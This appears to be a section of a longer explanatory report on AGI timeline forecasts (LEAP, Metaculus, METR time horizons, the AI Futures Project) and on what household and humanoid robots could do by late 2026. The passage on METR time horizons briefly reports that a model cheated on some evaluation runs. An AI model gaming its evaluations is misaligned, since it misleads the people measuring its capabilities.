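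The leaders of AI companies expect AGI much sooner than the panel does. *Introducing LEAP* contrasts the panel's forecasts with those of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that a system with all human cognitive abilities might come in five to ten years (2030 to 2035). His definition is at least as demanding as LEAP's, so it can't explain why his date is so much earlier. The panel's later date isn't necessarily more reliable, since Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent AI progress the most, and that experts had underestimated it too.

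### The AGI questions on Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. The platform combines users' forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones, and it scores users when a question resolves. They include some very good forecasters and some casual users, and nobody selects them to represent any profession or country.

Two of the platform's questions are about general intelligence, and both set several tests that a single system has to pass. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) sets fairly modest tests, none of which requires a body. The system has to pass a text-only Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, score in the top quarter on the mathematics part of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and learn to explore *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from 1984.

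The harder question is about "general AI" rather than "weakly general AI". To qualify, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose the machine, and do well on exam questions in dozens of subjects and on programming problems like those in job interviews. It must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, using any suitable robotic hardware.

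The model car is the question's only physical test. A pair of robot arms bolted to a workbench could pass it without walking, working in an unfamiliar kitchen or looking like a person. Passing would be a narrow gain by the standard of *Physical AI*, which covers many tasks, surroundings and bodies, even though the test is part of a question about general AI.

*Forecasting AGI*, an analysis of forecasts on several platforms, argues that robotic skill will probably be the last of the Metaculus question's requirements to be met, unless the programming benchmark contains too many errors for any system to reach the required score. An AI could then do all purely intellectual work while the question stayed open. A system might also pass all the tests and still be unable to replace people who work remotely. The question is therefore only a rough guide to AGI.

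| Event | Does it need a body? | Median date | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | No | September 2027 | 1,800 | Mid-2026 |
| AI passes a long, informed, adversarial Turing test | No | May 2029 | 175 | Autumn 2025 |
| General AI | Only to build a model car | April 2030 | 1,900 | November 2026 |
| Humanoid robot that the public judges indistinguishable from humans | Yes | August 2056 | 66 | Autumn 2025 |

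Forecasts for the long Turing test give some idea of how much the model car requirement delays the expected date of general AI. According to Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), forecasters in autumn 2025 expected an AI to fool determined and well-informed judges by May 2029. In forecasts made at about the same time, general AI was expected in 2033. AI was already good at exams and programming in 2025, so most of the extra four years presumably allowed for the robot that has to assemble the car. However, different groups answered the two questions, and ten times as many people answered the one about general AI.

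### How the Metaculus dates have moved

The median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved later during 2025 and then moved back. It was 4 April 2030 in early 2025, October 2033 by October 2025, November 2030 by mid-2026, and 15 April 2030 in November 2026, when the question was still open. The latest date is only 11 days after the first, but 21 months passed between the two forecasts, so the expected wait fell from just over five years to less than three and a half.

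Metaculus forecasts for the arrival of AGI were moving later in October 2025 and earlier in November 2026. Over the whole period, forecasters seem to have returned to roughly their original view, but they became more confident that AGI won't take decades. In late October 2025, the upper quartile of their forecast was June 2045, meaning they gave AGI a one-in-four chance of arriving after that date. By mid-2026, the upper quartile was October 2036.

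The forecast for weakly general AI has moved differently. In early 2025 the median on Metaculus was 2026, with quartiles at 2025 and 2029. By mid-2026 the median was September 2027 and the question hadn't resolved. This delay is odd, since weakly general AI is the easier target and AI got much better over that period. The likely reason is that a single system has to pass every test and be, in the question's words, "devised, tested, and publicly announced". Companies have little to gain from making their best model explore an old Atari game under somebody else's rules. These checkable conditions probably make the date later, although Sarma and colleagues think that such conditions make the platform's dates earlier.

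Some of the answers are inconsistent. In mid-2026 forecasters expected superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability, 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding 28 months to September 2027, their date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before their date for general AI. Strictly, medians can't be added like this, and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence (357, against 1,900 for general AI). Even so, it is strange to expect superintelligence before an AI that can assemble a model car. Forecasters may think of superintelligence as purely intellectual and allow extra time for robotics, or they may never have compared the two answers.

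The platform's voting on reasons is even less reliable. In October 2025, on the page for Anthony's question, users had given 22 votes to the suggestion that weakly general AI would come later if an AI enrolled at an art school in Vienna, and one vote to a suggestion about whether AI agents could reliably carry out more than 50 steps in a row. The votes don't count toward the median, but some of the voters may also have submitted forecasts that do.

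### A robot nobody can tell from a human

Metaculus' *When will a humanoid robot be created* (2023) collects forecasts of when there will be a humanoid robot that the general public judges indistinguishable from humans. In late 2024 the median forecast was February 2050, with quartiles at 2037 and 2073, and forecasters gave a 13% chance that no such robot would be created before 2100. By September 2025 the median was August 2056.

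The six-year delay is probably weak evidence about robots. The number of forecasters had risen from 63 to 66, and in a group that small, a few new or revised forecasts could have moved the date. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight, which makes a small group's median even less stable. The question may stay open until 2100, and few forecasters can expect to find out how accurate they were. The median is therefore a reasonable summary of what interested amateurs think, but not much more. The range from 2037 to 2073 is a better guide to their views than either median.

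Much also depends on how long and how closely the public gets to look. A robot might fool visitors at a trade fair for five minutes if it sat behind a desk in good lighting and the visitors didn't choose the topics. An artificial person would have to convince people who saw it up close every day for months. A respondent could reasonably answer 2037 for the first test and 2073 for the second.

In autumn 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected a lifelike humanoid about 23 years after general AI. This is the most direct estimate available of the gap between AGI and an artificial person, but it shares the weaknesses of the two forecasting questions behind it. The forecast date for general AI has since moved forward by more than three years, so the gap may have changed.

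Taking one date from LEAP and the other from Metaculus would give a misleading measure of this gap, because the difference between the two groups is as large as the difference between the two events. The LEAP experts' overall median for AGI falls in 2057 or 2058, a year or two after the Metaculus median for a robot that passes for human. Read together, those dates would mean that the complete imitation of a human body arrives slightly before a machine that can do office work, which nobody in either group believes. The LEAP experts expect slower progress than Metaculus forecasters do, or at least set a stricter test.

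In mid-2026, Metaculus users gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks would be on sale for $20,000 by 2030. Their reasons included progress in learning from video, Chinese government support and the many robots, including some humanoids, that already cost less than that. They also listed uncertainty about the resolution criteria as a reason for a higher probability, presumably because a generous reading might count a rather limited robot.

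A 74% chance of a cheap robot that learns to stack shelves by 2030 is consistent with a median of 2056 for a lifelike one, because stacking shelves doesn't require convincing skin. Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, a set of forecasts about American jobs, quotes professional forecasters who are more cautious even about ordinary physical work. Ľuboš Saloky considers humanoid robots experimental because they use a lot of energy, move slowly, cost too much and lack mature perception and dexterity. Yann Riviere adds that replacing seven million workers would take an enormous number of robots, whatever each robot could do. Another forecaster disagrees and expects real effects in the near term, because robot companies are targeting these jobs.

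In mid-2026, the median forecast of 28 people on Metaculus was that about 40% of working-age Americans would have jobs five years after AGI, compared with about 60% in recent years. The figure is very rough, because the group is small and the interquartile range runs from 18% to 56%. Still, it implies that they don't expect machines to be doing everyone's work within five years of AGI.

### What the public expects

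Members of the public who take part in LEAP usually expect slower progress than the experts. In the first three waves, their median forecast was for less AI progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and for more in 21%. They expected driverless cars to provide 12% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, against the experts' 20%, and generative AI to assist with 10% of working hours, against 18%. On the question about eight-hour software tasks, their date of 2037 was seven years later than the experts'.

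These people aren't typical members of the public. Most of them had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute weighted their answers to match the American population, which can correct for differences in age or education, but not for how much they enjoy forecasting or have already thought about when AI will be able to do a day's programming.

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In 2023, the median American respondent expected sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings, within only five years, and one in five believed that some AI systems were already sentient. Taken at face value, the two surveys imply that the public expects machines with feelings in 2028, nine years before it expects machines that can reliably do a day's programming, in 2037.

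Whether the public seems to expect slow or fast progress in AI depends largely on which question a pollster asks. LEAP's participants had to forecast a score on a particular test, which encouraged them to consider how far AI has to go. "Sentient AI" has no agreed test, and people who have had a friendly conversation with a chatbot may feel that it is close. Neither survey shows that ordinary people have a settled date for AGI in mind.

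### Forecasts of AI with feelings

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in early 2025 about digital minds, defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. Respondents included philosophers, AI researchers, forecasters and specialists in digital minds. Their median estimates were a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle, a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030 and a 65% chance by 2100. LEAP's experts don't give AGI a 20% chance until 2039. The comparison is loose, because people who study digital minds probably take the possibility more seriously than most, but it suggests that some experts think machines could have feelings before they have general ability. No resolution criteria could settle the matter at present, since researchers don't agree on how to tell whether a machine feels anything. The forecasts also include programs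 with no body or face.

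## Why do some forecasters expect AGI within a few years?

Forecasts that AGI will arrive within a few years rest on two arguments. One is that the length of task an AI can complete doubles every few months, so a few more doublings would take it from a day's work to a month's. The other is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, so future progress may come faster than past progress did. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The experts on the LEAP panel give a less than 20% chance that AGI, as the panel defines it, will arrive before 2039.

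### Extending the time-horizon trend

If the time horizon, measured in human working time, is now $h$ and doubles every $d$ days, the number of days until it reaches a target $H$ is

$$T = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{H}{h}\right)$$

The logarithm counts the doublings. Going from one hour to eight takes three of them, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

METR (2026) estimated in January that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and every 197 days over its whole record. The starting point for extrapolation is less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has struggled to measure newer models. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, METR's estimate for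 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/12), or 3.8, doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that takes 497 days, which gives June 2027. For an 80% success rate, the best starting point is the horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes that METR published for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos by early May 2026. The 80% dates below assume that this horizon doubles as quickly as the 50% horizon.

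| Task | Success rate | Starting horizon | Date if $d$ = 131 days | Date if $d$ = 197 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 50% | 12 hours, February 2026 | Already reached | Already reached |
| 8 hours | 80% | 3.1 hours, May 2026 | October 2026 | January 2027 |
| One month | 50% | 12 hours, February 2026 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| One month | 80% | 3.1 hours, May 2026 | May 2028 | June 2029 |

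The choice of doubling time matters more for distant targets. It moves the eight-hour date by three months, but the one-month dates by eight months or a year. For a year's work at 50% success, the two doubling times give autumn 2028 and January 2030. The one-month date also ranges from July 2026 to November 2027, depending on where in Cotra's interval the projection starts.

LEAP's experts expected 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the superforecasters expected it by 2028, so both groups must have expected the trend to slow down a lot.

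None of the dates in the table is a date for AGI. To get one, a forecaster has to assume that a system able to do a month of software work could also do, or soon learn, nearly all other mental work. That is a big assumption, because programmers can check software automatically and there is a vast amount of it to learn from. Forecasters with short dates reply that software is the one skill AI needs to improve AI.

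### When AI speeds up AI research

Suppose AGI is five years away at the old pace of progress (the number is invented). If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast and that speed-up stays constant, the wait falls to 2.9 years. If the speed-up starts at 1.7 and doubles every year, because better AI does better research, the wait falls to 1.6 years.

Speeding up progress is much harder than speeding up people's work. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to run, doing the other half 1.7 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.26 times as fast. To make the whole project 1.7 times as fast, they would have to do their own part almost six times as fast.

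METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomised experiment on how much AI helps people do research. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training program run faster, with help from either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The speed-up is relative to using an older AI, not to working without AI, and the pilot used a single task with a clear score.

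Evidence about overall progress changed the most minds. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing researchers and studying internal data, for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and they guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

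Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's analysis of scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

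### The AI Futures Project's move to 2027

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to revise the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Progress is roughly 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, so they estimate the speed-up from AI alone at about 1.7 times. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

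The update forecasts two milestones. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) exists when a company would rather keep its AIs and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and the authors say it could automate all white-collar work. In August the most bullish author, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. By November all the authors thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027. Their individual forecasts for the chance of TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

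They compared several methods of dating SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-times speed-up now | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in how much each ECI point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
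| Exponential growth in how much AI helps researchers, by their own account | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods share data and several depend on Anthropic. The earliest date also comes from a model that had just failed a test. In August, even its most aggressive version assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. Removing the runs that didn't match the new evidence doesn't fix whatever made them so common. Requiring the runs to also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May moved the dates later.

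The authors published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warn of possible modelling errors, but think it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions. They couldn't settle why the model had been wrong. They also note that the dates may be too early, because researchers may exaggerate how much AI helps them, or too late, because several of the simple methods leave out further automation. The forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

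The step from SAR to TED-AI needs its own argument. An AI that is superb at AI research doesn't automatically know how to run an insurance office, but a company with thousands of copies of it could use them to train one that does. The range of 35–65% suggests the authors disagree about how long that would take.

TED-AI is at least as demanding as LEAP's AGI, since it has to beat top experts rather than the professional at the 90th percentile, so the AI Futures Project's much earlier dates can't be due to an easier definition. LEAP's experts answered in spring 2026, before METR's assessment, and some may have changed their minds since. But new evidence would have to be extraordinary to close a twenty-year gap. Most of the disagreement is probably about whether automated research would keep speeding itself up.

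### Company leaders and "AGI 2027"

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues reported that leaders of the top AI companies expected AGI within one to four years (2027 to 2030). *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts their forecasts at two to five years. It points out that these leaders want to promote their products and raise money, but also that they see new systems before anyone else. Its author expects progress to be slower than the leaders say, though possibly by only a few years.

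OpenAI has published a more precise target, which is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It repeated this aim in September 2026 in *Research acceleration* (2026) and announced that it had reached its earlier goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher is a less demanding target than SAR because it would still work under human supervision. OpenAI doesn't call either system AGI, and it expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its researchers' output of code and experiments.

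The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, published its 2026 edition on 8 October with nine predictions for the following year. One of them, listed in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), reads in full "AGI 2027." It has no definition, probability or resolution criteria, so the editors, who plan to grade it in 2027, will first have to decide what it meant. The other eight are much more specific. One is that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led research on new models when both have the same time and computing power. The editors grade their own predictions, and since 2018 they have counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

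### Do the benchmarks resemble real work?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Such a gap is likely because companies train models by rewarding success, which works best when a computer can check the answer at once. Nobody can check that quickly whether a new research direction was a good choice. When their project had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

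METR has found similar weaknesses. For its November update, it had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

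AI agents have had mixed results on AI companies' own work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that runs OpenAI's models.

Naam (2026) uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue against the extrapolations. He estimates that the best models in September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's kind of task, 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI. The ratio is 33 when he compares the same models on both kinds of work.

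A ratio of 33 is only about five doublings. If horizons on real work also doubled every 131 days, they would run less than two years behind the benchmarks, and a forecast of 2027 would become 2029. The more important part of Naam's argument is therefore that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, these forecasts are too early by far more than two years.

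But four months is a short period, and other evidence suggests faster improvement. OpenAI reported in November that success on the two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March, when it was 23%. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Naam also discusses the objections that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data he used and that some real tasks may be impossible, which would limit any AI's success rate.

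The 12-minute figure also depends on requiring 80% success. In the simplified formula for the time horizon, a single curve with a 50% horizon of about two hours fits both the 80% horizon of 12 minutes and the 46% success rate at around three hours. So OpenAI's agents can often do long tasks, but they fail too many short ones. That is a serious weakness for anyone who has to check every result, but it may not matter much to a company that can run the same experiment ten times and keep the best result.

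### Will the trend hold?

The trend has sped up so far. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The trend could slow again, because part of the recent gain came from devoting a rapidly growing share of computing power to reinforcement learning, the training by reward that suits checkable tasks, and that share can't keep growing rapidly once it is large.

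The measure could also mislead. Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 3-minute ones, so models could pass through that range quickly without improving much. A doubling time that includes that range will be too short for predicting progress on longer tasks. Forecasters can partly avoid the problem by using only recent models, whose horizons are well beyond 30 minutes, but METR has too few long tasks to measure those models precisely.

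*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in those estimates could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress. One bias remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, it would have underestimated the length of those tasks and possibly the rate of progress.

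### Evidence that the public can't see

METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence its staff had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not settle the argument.

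In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the redactions make the public case weaker than the one METR saw. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI.) He notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Mythos came out and no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible and points out that OpenAI has published more about its internal results.

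The public evidence is also consistent with a smaller speed-up. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was 1.4 times rather than 1.9. The difference arises either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the true figure is 1.4 and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI has made progress about 1.3 times as fast. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz. Much of the move to 2027 depends on which explanation is right.

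In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Capability and adoption

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast society changes will depend on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years, so the useful question is how to make testing faster too. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the label doesn't mean that they expect AI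 to have a small effect.

This objection applies more to forecasts of rapid social change than to dates for AGI. Slow adoption would delay AGI only if it slowed AI research, and AI companies are unusually quick to adopt their own products. But they still need chips, power stations and money, and faster research doesn't make data centres quicker to build.

### What each method can show

Sarma and colleagues review the main forecasting methods and find the field immature. No AGI forecasts have been resolved yet, so no one's accuracy can be checked against them. AI systems often reach the top scores on the field's benchmarks within two years, and few outsiders have tested its most influential forecasting models.

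Surveys and open platforms such as Metaculus show what people expect and how their expectations change, but the dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. Models based on computing power have firmer inputs, since the cost of chips and the size of investments follow patterns that economists can study. Their central estimates are in the 2030s, but they depend on an assumption about how much computing power AGI requires, which nobody knows. Extending a trend in test scores predicts when AI will reach a given score, if the trend continues. A scenario such as *AI 2027* can show how one event might lead to another and what a government should prepare for, but a detailed story isn't more probable just because it is easy to imagine.

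The reviewers think the move towards earlier dates across these methods strengthens the signal. It does, but by less than if the methods were independent, because people who answer surveys, forecast on Metaculus and build models all read about the same new systems.

They advise governments to choose warning signs in advance instead of waiting for agreement on a date. Their own signs include AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own and the automation of more than half of AI research. If METR's trend continues, AI would reach 50% success on month-long software tasks between June 2027 and February 2028, so these signs could appear soon even if AGI doesn't.

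### Dates for work at a computer

Almost every target in these forecasts is mental work that an AI can do through a computer. Someone can therefore expect SAR in 2027 and still accept the Metaculus median of 2056 for a robot that passes for human. To expect the robot sooner, they would also have to argue that automated researchers could quickly solve the problems of building and training a body.

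## What can humanoid and household robots do now, and what holds them back?

By late 2026 robots could find their way around buildings, walk over rough ground and pick goods in warehouses, but none could do a household's ordinary chores without help. The main difficulty is handling unfamiliar objects, which makes up most of housework. An artificial person would also have to look and move like a human, and engineers have come close to that only for separate features, such as the walk or the face.

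### Epoch AI's grades

In 2026 Epoch AI graded autonomous robots on 14 tasks. It judged each task by the best robot for the job, humanoid or not, and left out robots that follow a fixed script or have a human operator.

| Grade | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assemble IKEA furniture; cook simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown single skills under severe constraints | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects precisely; water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash |
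| Validated in lab | Most of the skills work fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sort packages on a conveyor; fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a limited area or role | Carry a person through a building; deliver food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and it pays | Pick and place varied goods; inspect things underwater |

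None of the six household tasks had got beyond the laboratory. Warehouse robots have an easier job because a company can design the building around them. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, handles items from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed and calls for a person when it can't manage one. Roboticists told Epoch AI that robots in such warehouses succeed more than 99% of the time.

Robots' reliability at folding laundry falls quickly as the items vary. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. Figure's humanoid loaded and unloaded a dishwasher and added the detergent, but it left out the cutlery. No robot had cleaned a whole kitchen or made pasta. The nearest thing to furniture assembly was a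 robot at Berkeley that held one type of plank in place while a person drove all the screws.

Robots typically took 3 to 10 times as long as people. Epoch AI doesn't consider this the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. Those hours make up for working at a third of human speed, since the robot still does nearly seven hours of human work a day, but not for working at a tenth, when it does only two. Speed matters less at home, since the owner can go out while the robot works.

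Epoch AI identifies the main bottleneck as robots' difficulty in transferring skills to new situations. Most demonstrations used a robot trained on one task in one place, and only those of laundry and tidying gave good evidence of broader ability. Physical Intelligence's robot folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. The company also trained a tidying model on data from about 104 homes, and in new homes it did nearly as well as a model trained on data from the homes used for testing. Nobody had tested harder variations, such as dried-on food or a dishwasher that is already almost full.

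The roboticist Rodney Brooks is less impressed. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a blog post from mid-2026, he calls the "homes" in humanoid demonstrations movie sets, with wide clear walkways and no people around. He says that no laboratory has shown a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. He knows the problem well, having co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, although he now also has a firm that makes a different kind of robot for warehouses. His standard is much higher than Physical Intelligence's. Success in several new homes shows that a robot's skills do transfer, but not that it could cope with a home that has a narrow staircase and a dog.

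### What changed by late 2026

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable model of this type. At Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, it and a second model controlled Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik. The robot picked metal brackets out of loose bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed, with 96% success. But DeepMind didn't disclose how many trials it ran, how long they lasted or whether the robot kept up with the line, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

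The new model improved most on some tasks that its predecessor couldn't do at all. 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success at closing the lid of a toolbox rose from 0% to 93%, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%. These are large gains in a short time, but the robot still fails at sweeping about half the time, so it needs a person's help.

General-purpose language models can now control robots, although they weren't originally built for it. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Across ten tasks, each model made 100 of these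 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

Results varied enormously around the average, depending on the task. GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes at playing melodies on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a moving cart. Every model could walk the robot to its goal. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none put any laundry in the washing machine. Figure's humanoid could already load a dishwasher, but Figure had trained it to, while the language models had five attempts to work it out.

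Progress has been very fast since September. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a firm that evaluates robot models, combines results from many benchmarks. On five benchmarks that the firm has tracked since January 2025, the best model in August could do 25% of the tasks at least 80% of the time. By November the figure was 43%, more than twice the rise of the whole year before. In one test with real robots, the best language model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in computing.

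Playground calculates that the figure will be nine in ten if the pace since September lasts another year. At the pace of the past two years, it will be about a quarter. The faster trend depends heavily on two models that came out eight days apart, so it could be a single jump. Even so, the faster trend is a good reason not to treat Epoch AI's grades as fixed.

### Why 95% is not enough

A chore is a series of steps, and one failure can spoil all of it. If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, the chance of finishing the chore is

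$$P = p^n$$

For a chore of 20 steps, that gives:

| Success per step | Success on the whole chore | Failures in ten chores a day |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | About six a day |
| 99% | 82% | About two a day |
| 99.5% | 90% | About one a day |
| 99.9% | 98% | About one every five days |

So a robot that gets each step right 95% of the time would fail at most chores, and even at 99.9% its owner would have something to clear up every week. By the same calculation, if the 96% in the Mercedes-Benz trial refers to single brackets, all ten in a container would be right only two times in three.

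A robot that notices its mistakes can do much better than this. If it can retry each failed step once, and each try has a 95% chance of success, it will fail both tries only once in 400 times. Its chance of finishing the 20-step chore then rises from 36% to 95%. Figure's humanoid did something like this in an hour-long demonstration of package sorting, where it occasionally struggled but recovered. But a second try doesn't help once a glass is broken, and a robot that can't see clear glass properly will probably miss it again. Mistakes in cooking are especially hard to fix because the food keeps cooking while the robot tries again.

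### Robots on sale and the people who operate them

1X, a Norwegian-American company, sells a household humanoid called NEO. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, gives its price as $20,000, or $499 a month, and says the first robots are due in American homes in late 2026. Operators would steer it at first because it couldn't yet work fully on its own. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described NEO as controlled by an operator in a virtual reality headset. Customers are therefore paying partly for a remote worker who can see inside their homes.

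Other robots also depend on people, though less visibly. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots in offices and on campuses for six months, but operators had to take over in many unusual situations. Brooks points out that food delivery robots always have a remote operator on call. The number of robots shipped is therefore a poor measure of what robots can do, unless the maker also publishes how much of the work its operators do.

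Remote operation helps show whether a robot's body or its control software is holding it back. If a skilled operator can empty a dishwasher through the robot's cameras and hands, the body is good enough for that job and only the software is missing. If the operator keeps dropping the plates, better software alone may not fix the problem.

Humanoids also do little paid work outside the home. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Agility Robotics, which went public in November, had $174,362 of revenue in the first half of 2026 and three robots at its main customer. It also quotes Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, who estimates that customers worldwide installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025. Zhou thinks only a few thousand are working, and that people bought most of the others for entertainment.

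Humanoid robots are limited partly because legs make most jobs harder. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), the roboticist Joydeep Biswas said that a humanoid is rarely the best tool today. A robot on wheels has a stable base, so to move a block it mainly has to plan positions, while a humanoid also has to control forces, speeds and balance. Companies that only want the work done can choose wheels, but anyone trying to build an artificial person has to solve the harder problem of controlling a body with legs.

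### Moravec's paradox

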